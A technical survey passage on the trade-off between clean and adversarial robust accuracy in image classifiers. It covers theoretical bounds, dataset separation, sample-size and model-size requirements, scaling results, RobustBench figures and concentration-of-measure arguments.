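Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 6 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5, so each point of robust accuracy came with a much larger loss of clean accuracy. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.1, raising the weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a point.

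A theorem justifies the two terms. For two classes, f(x) is a single score whose sign is the answer. With the hinge loss φ(z) = max(0, 1 − z), the theorem gives

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \big[R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big] + \mathbb{E}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi\big(f(x')f(x)/\lambda\big)$$

where R*_nat is the lowest natural error that any classifier can reach, R_φ is the average hinge loss on unaltered inputs and R*_φ is its lowest possible value. Reducing the right-hand side therefore reduces a ceiling on robust error.

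Zhang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For any value between 0 and 1, there is a distribution, a score function and a λ for which the left-hand side equals that value and the right-hand side exceeds it by an arbitrarily small amount. So no smaller ceiling of this form holds for every distribution. The proof uses a specially constructed distribution and does not establish whether photographs follow a similar one. It also does not show that accuracy and robustness must conflict when the ceiling is tight. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks to tell handwritten 1s from 3s, the two sides of the inequality differed by less than 0.007, but accuracy and robustness barely conflicted. Ordinary training made no errors on that task, and TRADES reached robust accuracy above 99.3%.

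### Whether the attack changes the true label

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, objected that the attacker in the Tsipras model changes the true label, not just the classifier's prediction.

With the numbers used above, when the attack alters a +1 example whose first feature is correct, x₁ favours +1 by odds of 19 to 1. The 10,000 weak features typically favour −1 by odds of e¹⁸ to 1, or about 66 million to 1. Anyone who knew the distribution and saw only the altered example would answer −1, yet the definition of robust accuracy counts that answer as an error. Stutz and colleagues worked through the case in which the first feature is wrong, where all the evidence favours −1. They proposed that an altered input should count as an adversarial example only if its original label is still the most probable. By that standard the attack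 is invalid, and the theorem no longer shows a trade-off. Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating pieces has the same problem, because the attacker can move any point into a piece where the other label is correct.

Stutz and colleagues acknowledged that their conclusion depends on this definition. Photographs show why one might reject it. A person looking at a picture of a cat decides that it is a cat, and still does so after someone adds a faint pattern that otherwise occurs only in pictures of dogs. If x₁ represents what people see and the weak features represent patterns they miss, the original label stays correct and the theorem keeps its force. The mathematics cannot settle this, because the model contains no person. (Where an attack does change what people see, ignoring it is a fault in its own right, and later work examined networks with that fault.)

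The Tsipras attacker turns an example into a typical member of another class, so a better test is whether attacks on real images do the same. Stutz and colleagues found that they do not. On EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, attacks altered background pixels that are constant in genuine images, so the results did not look like data from any class. On an artificial set of letters in 1,000 fonts, the researchers searched for the genuine image of the same letter and font closest to each altered image, and almost always found the original.

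They also varied the number of training images from 250 to 40,000. Test error fell as the number grew, but without adversarial training the success rate of attacks hardly changed, and they concluded that better accuracy does not reduce robustness. This evidence is weaker than it seems because attacks on one of their network types succeeded almost 100% of the time at every training set size, so its robustness could hardly have fallen further.

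### How far apart the classes are

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, approached the question by measuring real datasets. If pictures from different classes are far enough apart, no small change can turn one into another. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each of four datasets they found the smallest ℓ∞ distance between pictures with different labels, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

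| Dataset | Smallest distance from test to training set | Smallest distance within the training set | Usual attack radius ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet (animals) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Every distance is more than 2ε. These figures exclude a handful of bad examples. In SVHN, for instance, one picture appeared twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5.

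They then proved that whenever classes are r-separated, a classifier exists with perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r. The classifier measures the distance from an input to the nearest point of each class and chooses the closest class. An unaltered example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A change smaller than r moves each distance by less than r, so the right class stays closer than r, every other class stays farther than r, and the answer does not change. In CIFAR-10, r would be 0.106, more than three times the usual attack radius. Dividing the distances by r gives a score function with Lipschitz constant 1/r, so a robust classifier need not be steep.

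This theorem doesn't apply to the Tsipras dataset because its classes overlap. A normal distribution extends over all real numbers, so any set of weak feature values can occur with either label. Yang and colleagues also pointed out that the Tsipras bound applies only when ε is at least twice η, whereas typical attack radii are well below the separation they measured. They concluded that the trade-off in image classification is "not intrinsic" and comes from current training methods.

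This conclusion goes further than their evidence. The theorem is about every picture a class could contain, but the table covers only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this, and argued that closer pairs must at least be rare, since the test sets contain none. But the measured separation has little to do with the classes. A distance of 0.212 in ℓ∞ means only that two pictures differ by 54 levels out of 255 in at least one of their 3,072 colour values, and most pairs of photographs differ by at least that much. When Yang and colleagues assigned labels at random, the smallest distances in CIFAR-10 were 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 from test to training set, both above 2ε. The theorem therefore implies that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for the randomly labelled pictures too, although it would be useless on any new picture.

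The average distances are also of little use to a classifier. With the true labels, the nearest training picture with a different label was at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.479 from a CIFAR-10 test picture. With random labels, the average was 0.475. Pictures of the same class are therefore hardly closer to each other than pictures of different classes.

Real networks can represent the classifier that the theorem proves to exist. When Yang and colleagues trained a network on the test images as well as the training images, it reached 100.00% clean and 99.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Learning such a function from the training set alone is difficult. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.8% clean and about 93% robust accuracy on training images, but 83.5% clean and 43.5% robust accuracy on test images.

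Better training can reduce part of this gap. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, raised both the clean and robust accuracy of TRADES. On SVHN, with 1/λ = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10, with 1/λ = 6, clean accuracy barely changed but robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. Ordinary training with dropout still had the best clean accuracy, at 96.7% on SVHN and 93.9% on CIFAR-10.

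Other researchers have tried to calculate the unavoidable robust error, starting from the Bayes error, which is the error rate of the best possible classifier. If 10% of the pictures of a certain kind are dogs and the rest are cats, the best classifier answers "cat" and is wrong 10% of the time. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) explains that robustness adds to this error because a robust classifier must give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each input, even if the most probable class changes within it. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the unavoidable robust error is larger than the Bayes error and computes upper bounds on robust accuracy for common datasets. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, cited two earlier calculations that found no unavoidable robust error on standard datasets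 at the usual radii. All such estimates depend on assumptions about pictures that are not in the dataset.

### Which distributions produce the trade-off

Papers on training methods still often call the trade-off between accuracy and robustness inherent. *Robust Alignment* (2026) does, though it also cites theoretical work that casts doubt on this. The trade-off can be inherent for some data and not for others.

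Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, showed that the way a task is encoded can greatly affect robustness. Suppose that each of d features is uniform between 0 and 1, and that the label depends on whether the first feature exceeds ½. The best classifier makes no errors, and an ℓ∞ attacker can fool it only when the first feature is within ε of ½, so its robust error is 2ε. If the inputs are rearranged, without losing information, so that the label depends on whether the sum of all features exceeds d/2, the best classifier still makes no errors. But the attacker can now shift every feature slightly in the same direction, and the robust error is at least 1 − 1/(4dε²). With 3,072 features and ε = 8/255, the rearrangement raises the robust error from 6% to at least 92%.

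Real images behave similarly. Ding and colleagues rounded every pixel in MNIST to 0 or 1, which leaves the digits easy to read. They trained a network on the rounded digits using a method that proves robustness mathematically. It reached 97.7% clean accuracy, with a proven robust error of at most 3.0%. On the original digits, the same method achieved only 37.7%. Increasing the contrast of CIFAR-10 pictures or blurring MNIST digits also greatly changed the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks, while ordinary networks stayed about as accurate. One possible reason is that rounding turns the grey pixels at the edges of strokes black or white, which can move different digits further apart while ε stays the same. Ding and colleagues examined the distance between classes as a cause but reached no definitive answer.

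The tradeoff can be calculated exactly when the data come from a mixture of normal distributions. *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) studies two classes with means +μ and −μ and the same covariance, for which the most accurate and the most robust classifiers are both linear. If the features are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The most robust classifier against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change each feature by up to ε, uses the same rule after shrinking every mean towards zero by ε, and ignores any feature whose mean is smaller than ε in absolute value.

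The two classifiers coincide only if all the features that matter have means of the same size and that size is at least ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues considered this "unimaginable" in practice, so some trade-off is normal for such data. But they also proved that, for small ε and equally common classes, the loss of clean accuracy is at most of order ε². For example, suppose there are two features with variance 1 and means of 2 and 1. At ε = 0.5, switching to the most robust classifier lowers clean accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 0.2. At ε = 1, the most robust classifier ignores the weaker feature, which lowers clean accuracy by 1.0 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 2.7.

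The factor that multiplies ε² can grow with the number of features, so robustness to even a tiny ε can require a loss of clean accuracy. If we replace the weaker feature with 10,000 features of mean 0.03, as in the Tsipras model, and set ε to 0.06, the most accurate classifier has 99.98% clean accuracy and about 8% robust accuracy. The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has 97.7% clean and 97.4% robust accuracy. Its loss of 2.3 points in clean accuracy is unavoidable, but it gains almost 90 points in robust accuracy.

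Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, showed that under an ℓ2 attack, the most robust classifier behaves as if the attack had added the same extra variance τ in every direction. This lowers clean accuracy for any positive ε, even with unlimited data, unless the data vary equally in all the directions that separate the classes. For example, suppose two features have means of 1 and variances of 1 and 4. The most accurate classifier weights them 4 to 1. With τ = 2, the variances become 3 and 6, and the most robust classifier weights them 2 to 1. Clean accuracy falls from 86.8% to 85.6%, and robust accuracy rises from 66.7% to 68.1%.

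These formulas hold only for normal distributions. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) proved a much more general result for two classes, with no restriction on the classifier's shape. They compared the regions that the most accurate and the most robust classifiers assign to a class. Every point in one region is within a constant times √ε of the other region, or within a constant times ε if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. An earlier bound, of order ε^{1/(d+2)}, was almost uninformative for pictures, since that expression is about 0.999 when d = 3,072 and ε = 0.031.

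The smooth case fits the earlier result for normal distributions. If the boundary moves by an amount of order ε, the two classifiers disagree only in a strip of about that width, where the two classes are almost equally likely. The loss of clean accuracy is therefore of order ε². Morris and colleagues contrast this with Nakkiran's result that linear classifiers cannot be both accurate and robust on a particular problem. They take the two results to mean that some losses come from classifiers that are too simple.

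Their theorem shows that, for a fixed distribution, the loss of accuracy from robustness disappears as ε shrinks towards zero. This does not contradict Tsipras and colleagues, because their distribution changes with ε, and its weak features become weaker and more numerous as ε shrinks. The constant in the theorem also typically grows with the number of features, so the loss at 8/255 on photographs could still be large. The theorem guarantees that the most robust classifier is close to the most accurate one, but finding either takes data. Morris and colleagues' version for finite samples can require up to about ε^{−3d} examples, which for CIFAR-10 at the usual radius is a number with almost 14,000 digits.

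## The cost of limited data and limited model size, since 2018

The enormous sample sizes in Morris and colleagues' theorem raise the possibility that hardened networks lose accuracy because they are trained on too little data. They may also have too few parameters. If so, adding data or parameters should raise both clean and robust accuracy.

### How much more data robustness needs

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a simple artificial distribution. Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1, and d features. The features have means yθ, where the learner doesn't know θ, a list of d numbers of typical size 1. Each feature has normal noise with standard deviation σ, which can be as large as a constant times d^{1/4}.

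The learner estimates θ by averaging yx over the training examples. It then uses the entries of the estimate as weights and classifies a new input by the sign of the weighted sum. Suppose d is 10,000, every entry of θ is 1 or −1, and σ is 5. After one training example, the weights are mostly noise, but their errors nearly cancel in the sum, and clean accuracy is above 99.9%. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.5 can prevent this cancellation by pushing every feature against the sign of its weight, so robust accuracy is close to zero. With ten training examples, the weights are less noisy, and robust accuracy is above 99%.

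In general, this method needs about ε²√d examples for a robust error of 1%, and Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any classifier is barely above chance (50%). At a fixed ε, robust learning therefore takes about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning, apart from a logarithmic factor, and √d is about 55 for images the size of CIFAR-10's.

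How much extra data robustness requires depends on the distribution. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to +1 or −1 does not, because rounding undoes any change smaller than 1. Schmidt and colleagues suggested that this is why MNIST, whose pixels are mostly black or white, is an easy case. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network classified nearly all attacked training pictures correctly but only 47% of attacked test pictures.

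The extra data needed for robustness can also far exceed √d. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (Prach and Lampert, 2024) constructs data in which d − 1 features are +1 or −1 at random and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number. An ordinary classifier can make no errors by using only the last feature. An attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the others. With d = 17 there are 65,536 combinations, and 1,000 training examples cover at most 1.5% of them. These examples don't determine the labels of the remaining combinations, so the learned classifier's average robust accuracy is below 51%, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

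Prach and Lampert found a milder version of the same structure in CIFAR-10, a set of photographs whose labels don't come from an arbitrary rule. They split the pictures into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. The last 2,560 of the 3,072 directions contain only about 2% of the variation, yet an ordinary network that used only these classified about 85% of test pictures correctly. The first 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, but a network that used only those reached 43%. When they kept both groups and removed the directions in between, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy, while robust training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

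They also trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, for which a short calculation proves a lower bound on robust accuracy. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised this proven accuracy by about 5 points at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255. One such network had enough parameters for the data available, since it fitted the training pictures almost perfectly even at a radius of 1, but it did worse on new pictures.

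### When correct extra data lowers clean accuracy

These results explain why robust accuracy is lower than clean accuracy, but not why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because in the model of Schmidt and colleagues, learning more robustly does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows one way this drop in clean accuracy can arise even when a perfect model exists and every training label is correct.

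Their simplest example is a model that multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results. Suppose the true values of the first two weights are 1 and 0. The only training example is (0, 0, 1), which determines only the third weight. The learner picks the smallest weights that fit this example, so it sets the first two to 0 and gets only the first one wrong.

If we now add a correctly labelled example, (1, 1, 0) with target 1, the smallest weights that fit it are ½ and ½. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the inputs are uncorrelated and the second has an average square of 10, compared with 1 for the first, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The accurate example increases the error here because choosing the smallest weights splits the weight equally between the two inputs.

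Perturbed copies of training examples can have the same effect. Raghunathan and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to a few points on a staircase. The best curve through the original points is almost a straight line, which predicts well. Adding correctly labelled points just beside the originals forces the curve to flatten near each of them, and it then moves away from the staircase where data are rare. More data removes this problem. On CIFAR-10, the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew.

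Pictures are expensive to label, so in 2019 several groups proposed robust self-training, which also uses unlabelled ones. An ordinary network learns from the labelled pictures and then assigns labels to a large unlabelled collection. A second network trains on both sets, with one loss on the unaltered pictures and another on their worst permitted changes. Some of the ordinary network's labels are wrong, but training on them keeps the second network's predictions close to those of an accurate network.

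In the example with three weights, the method amounts to choosing, among the weights that fit both examples, those whose predictions on typical inputs are closest to the ordinary model's. These are 10/11 and 1/11, and the mean squared error falls to 0.09. The true weights also fit both examples, so moving from the ordinary model to the closest one that fits cannot increase the error. Raghunathan and colleagues used this argument to prove that robust self-training eliminates the loss for linear models with noiseless labels and unlimited unlabelled data.

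For deep networks, extra data reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. On CIFAR-10, robust self-training with 500,000 unlabelled pictures and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for standard adversarial training. Ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy without the unlabelled pictures and 96.4% with them. The fair comparison is with the network that also used those pictures, which leaves a loss of 4.6 points. For rotations and shifts, by contrast, a robustly self-trained network had 95.8% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training without the extra pictures.

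### A lower bound on the number of parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Let f be a function with p parameters, trained on n examples with d features each. Suppose that the labels contain noise of variance σ² and that f's mean squared error on the training data is σ² − γ, which is below the noise level. The function has then memorised some of the noise, and with high probability

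$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where Lip(f) is the Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 and the symbol ≳ hides constants and logarithms.

The theorem assumes that small changes to the parameters change the function only slightly, and that no parameter is extremely large. The labels must contain some noise, because otherwise a small, smooth function might fit them all. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry or be a mixture of groups that do. Isoperimetry means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, as with high-dimensional normal distributions and spheres. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) derives a lower bound without this assumption. *The Price of Robustness* (2026), a follow-up about classifiers, explains that isoperimetry improves on a more general inequality only for functions with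 moderate Lipschitz constants.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images (n) with 3,072 input dimensions each (d), so nd is about 154 million. If we ignore the constants and scale the inputs to a length of about 1, a network with 1.5 million parameters that memorises noise has a Lipschitz constant of at least 10. The bound falls to about 3 with 15 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million.

To prove the bound, suppose each label is +1 or −1 at random, and take one function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, it can't be near +1 on many inputs and near −1 on many others, so the chance that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly eᵖ functions that differ noticeably. One of them is likely to fit all the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

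A designer can relax this limit by adding parameters, whereas Bode's integral fixes a total. Bubeck and Sellke also showed that the bound is nearly tight. A function with a smooth bump around each training point fits the data with about nd parameters and a Lipschitz constant that does not grow with n or d, though it predicts nothing useful about new pictures.

The law also leaves several ways to be robust with fewer parameters. Bubeck and Sellke noted that the bound does not apply if training stops before the network memorises noise. A function can also be steep in a few places, as the bound requires, but flat around most pictures. Bubeck and Sellke estimated that robust networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, about a hundred times more than networks had at the time. They called this estimate highly speculative, partly because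 it depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs really occupy.

### Fewer features in a hardened network

Other work examines how a network uses its limited size. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. This works well as long as few features are active at once, but attackers can exploit the overlap. Suppose a feature's direction overlaps by 0.2 with those of 25 others. Raising one of the others by 0.5 shifts the feature by only 0.1. Raising all 25 by 0.1 is a change of the same ℓ2 size, but it shifts the feature by 0.5.

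Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. When they made features active less often, the networks represented more features per dimension and mostly became more vulnerable. Adversarial training made the networks represent fewer features. In one comparison, an ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as an adversarially trained one.

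Gorton and Lewis suggested that this lost capacity explains why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy. If so, a wider network should recover some of the loss. They did not test this, and their evidence from a realistic network is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to break a network's activity into a few features at a time, on ResNet18 image classifiers. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of more robust classifiers more accurately, as one would expect if those classifiers had less superposition. Prach and Lampert found that a robust network could fit all 50,000 of CIFAR-10's training pictures, which suggests that capacity is not the main constraint on that dataset, at least with that many pictures.

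### Generated images and scaling laws

Since 2021, researchers have extended CIFAR-10 with artificial pictures from diffusion models, programs that learn to produce new images by removing noise step by step. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used these pictures to measure how robustness depends on resources. They adversarially trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million pictures from generators of varying quality. For a generator of perfect quality, their fitted formula for the test loss, which combines clean and adversarial performance, is

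$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are positive constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more pictures shrink the second, but neither affects E.

The formula showed that earlier networks had been too large for their data. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6% robust accuracy, compared with 70.7% for the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 93.7% clean and 73.7% robust accuracy, which was then the record.

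They also predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited resources. To find out why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that had fooled their best network. Assuming people would classify all the other pictures correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged that 727 of the attacked pictures no longer clearly displayed the original class, and some clearly displayed a different one. This supports Stutz and colleagues' objection that an attack can change the true label, here for real photographs at the standard radius. Excluding those 727 pictures raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%.

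The panel had only three colleagues, and the attacks targeted the network rather than the people, so the match at 90% may be partly a coincidence. The more practical obstacle is computation, since Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for their own best network.

Size also helps outside this benchmark. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested large image networks mostly on random distortions, which are easier to resist than attacks. For two networks trained on the same pictures, one set of distortions had an average success rate of 33.3% on the smaller network and 22.0% on the larger. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) includes a case study of language models that detect spam, where the goal was to cut an attack's success rate to 10% while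 keeping ordinary accuracy within 2 points of its starting value. Larger models reached this goal with less defensive training relative to their original training, but no model reached it when the defensive training used a weaker attack.

### Clean and robust accuracy over time

If scarcity causes much of the loss, newer networks should do better on both measures. These are results for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255:

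| Year and method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| 2019, TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| 2020, TRADES with robust self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% |
| 2024, generated pictures and scaling laws | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2024, the same network with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 75.3% |

TRADES raised robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. The next two entries, which added data and computation, raised both. The table understates this progress because the first three robust accuracies come from a 20-step attack and the last two from AutoAttack, which is stronger.

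The last step came from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), which modifies a trained network without using more data or parameters. Whenever an internal value is close to its average over the training set, the method replaces it with that average. This removes small variations that attackers can exploit but that matter little on ordinary pictures. The replacement also has zero gradient, so some of the gain could come from gradient masking, although AutoAttack includes one attack that uses no gradients.

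MeanSparse networks had the highest robust accuracy in all four RobustBench rankings that Bunzel surveyed in July 2026, when the newest network listed was from 2024. ImageNet here means the standard version with 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-100 is a relative of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes:

| Dataset and attack radius | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best clean accuracy of any ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
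| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

Clean and robust accuracy have also improved together on ImageNet. In 2022, *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* reported 73.8% clean and 47.6% robust accuracy, the best on RobustBench at the time. The current leader is 5 points higher on clean accuracy and 14.5 points higher on robust accuracy.

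The frontier has therefore moved outward, and the tradeoffs that researchers measured in 2017 and 2019 were not close to any fixed limit. But a gap in clean accuracy remains. For the ℓ∞ attack, it is 6 points on CIFAR-10 and 21 on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but only a tenth as many per class. A shortage of data would produce this pattern, but so would a harder task, since CIFAR-100 includes many similar classes that a model can more easily confuse after a small change to the image.

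## What high-dimensional geometry requires, since 2018

More data and larger networks reduce a classifier's errors but seldom eliminate them. In 2018, several groups proved that when inputs have many dimensions, even a classifier with a small error rate can have an adversarial example close to almost every input. Their theorems hold however the classifier is designed or trained, but only for certain kinds of data.

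### How a few errors come close to everything

The theorems rely on an effect called concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 1% of the points on a sphere of radius 1, and these points form a round cap at the north pole. In three dimensions, a point on the equator is 1.27 away from the nearest error. In 500 dimensions, it is only 0.10 away, although two random points are about 1.41 apart.

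This happens because the squares of a point's 500 coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√500, or 0.045. A point's height above the equator is one of these coordinates, so almost all points lie near the equator. A cap that contains 1% of them therefore reaches down to a height of about 0.10.

Arranging the errors differently does not help, because the isoperimetric inequality for spheres implies that, among all sets covering 1% of the surface, a cap is on average the farthest from the other points. A similar inequality holds for normal distributions, which is why Bubeck and Sellke's law covers them. Another holds for strings of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a result that, for random strings of n bits, an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits can raise a classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%.

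### Three theorems and their assumptions

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied data spread evenly over two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, where a classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They proved that if the classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n. Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, which is 2.33 for p = 99%.

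One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random test points in 500 dimensions, but an attack that moved points only along the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18. They also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and the distances were all close to the maximum the theorem allows. On these data, a network can become much more robust only by making far fewer errors. Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

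The bound does not limit a perfect classifier, and one exists for these data. With enough training points, a simple network with squared activations learned it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that makes almost no errors on these data, with or without an attack. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps. The average loss kept falling while the worst-case loss rose. The network became less robust as a side effect of the training objective, since the geometry allowed it to stay perfect.

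Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, covered pictures of any kind, with colour values between 0 and 1, as long as no class is too concentrated. They required the probability density of a class to be at most U times that of completely random pictures. If a classifier assigns at most half of all possible pictures to that class, the share of the class that it gets wrong or that an attacker can change within an ℓ2 distance of ε is at least

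$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

For completely random pictures, U is 1, and the share is 93% at the usual radius of 0.5 and 99.97% at a radius of 1. But U grows very quickly once pictures have any structure. If each of the 3,072 colour values in a class's pictures is random within a range 1% narrower than the full one, U is about 26 trillion. The formula then guarantees nothing for changes smaller than about 2.1. For an ℓ∞ attack with a radius of 8/255, it guarantees nothing even when U is 1.

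Shafahi and colleagues also showed that a large number of dimensions does not by itself make classifiers more vulnerable to adversarial examples. Replacing every pixel of a handwritten digit with a 2 × 2 block gives the picture four times as many dimensions. The ℓ2 change needed to fool the best classifier doubles, but so does the picture's ℓ2 norm, so robust classification is no harder. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 were far more vulnerable than networks trained on digits enlarged to almost the same number of dimensions, even after adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed this at least partly to the greater variety of the photographs. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) explains that if natural pictures occupy a tiny enough share of all possible pictures, theorems of this kind cannot settle whether adversarial examples are inevitable.

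Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the density condition with Talagrand's transport inequality, which limits how widely a class can spread. A normal distribution satisfies it if its standard deviation is at most σ in every direction. So do even distributions on spheres, and smooth transformations of normal distributions such as some image generators produce. If a classifier's error rate on the class is r, an ℓ2 attacker starts to succeed with high probability once the allowed change exceeds

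$$\varepsilon_0 = \sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/r)}$$

At twice this size, robust accuracy is no higher than r.

For photographs, this threshold is probably far above the usual radius, because σ must be at least as large as the standard deviation in the direction in which the images vary most. The colour values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25. Prach and Lampert found that 16 directions contain 72% of the variation, so the standard deviation along at least one of them is 2.9 or more. If single classes vary about as much as the whole dataset, the threshold at an error rate of 4.5% is at least 7, compared with a usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

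Dohmatob also states a version for ℓ∞ attacks, with a threshold √d times smaller for d features, but this version cannot be right in general. For example, suppose the data follow a normal distribution with 3,072 features, and a classifier errs only when the first feature is more than 2.33σ above its mean, which happens 1% of the time. By Dohmatob's formula, an attacker who can change every feature by 0.11σ would reduce robust accuracy to at most 1%. But only the change to the first feature affects this classifier, so its robust accuracy is still 98.7%.

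### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Photographs may not satisfy these assumptions, but random noise added to a photograph follows a known distribution. Ford and colleagues used this in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* to connect robustness to adversarial examples with robustness to random noise, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

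Suppose that near some picture, a classifier's decision boundary is flat, so that its errors fill a half-space. If we add normal noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value, only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. If noise causes an error with probability μ, which is below ½, the boundary must therefore be at a distance of

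$$\sigma\,|\Phi^{-1}(\mu)|$$

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the distance to the boundary is 0.1 × 2.33, or about 0.23. The noise has a typical length of σ√d, or about 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture (0.1 × √3,072). The classifier withstands 99% of random changes of that length, but a change 24 times shorter can fool it if it points straight at the boundary. If the picture had only three colour values, the noise would have a typical length of 0.17, which is less than the distance to the boundary.

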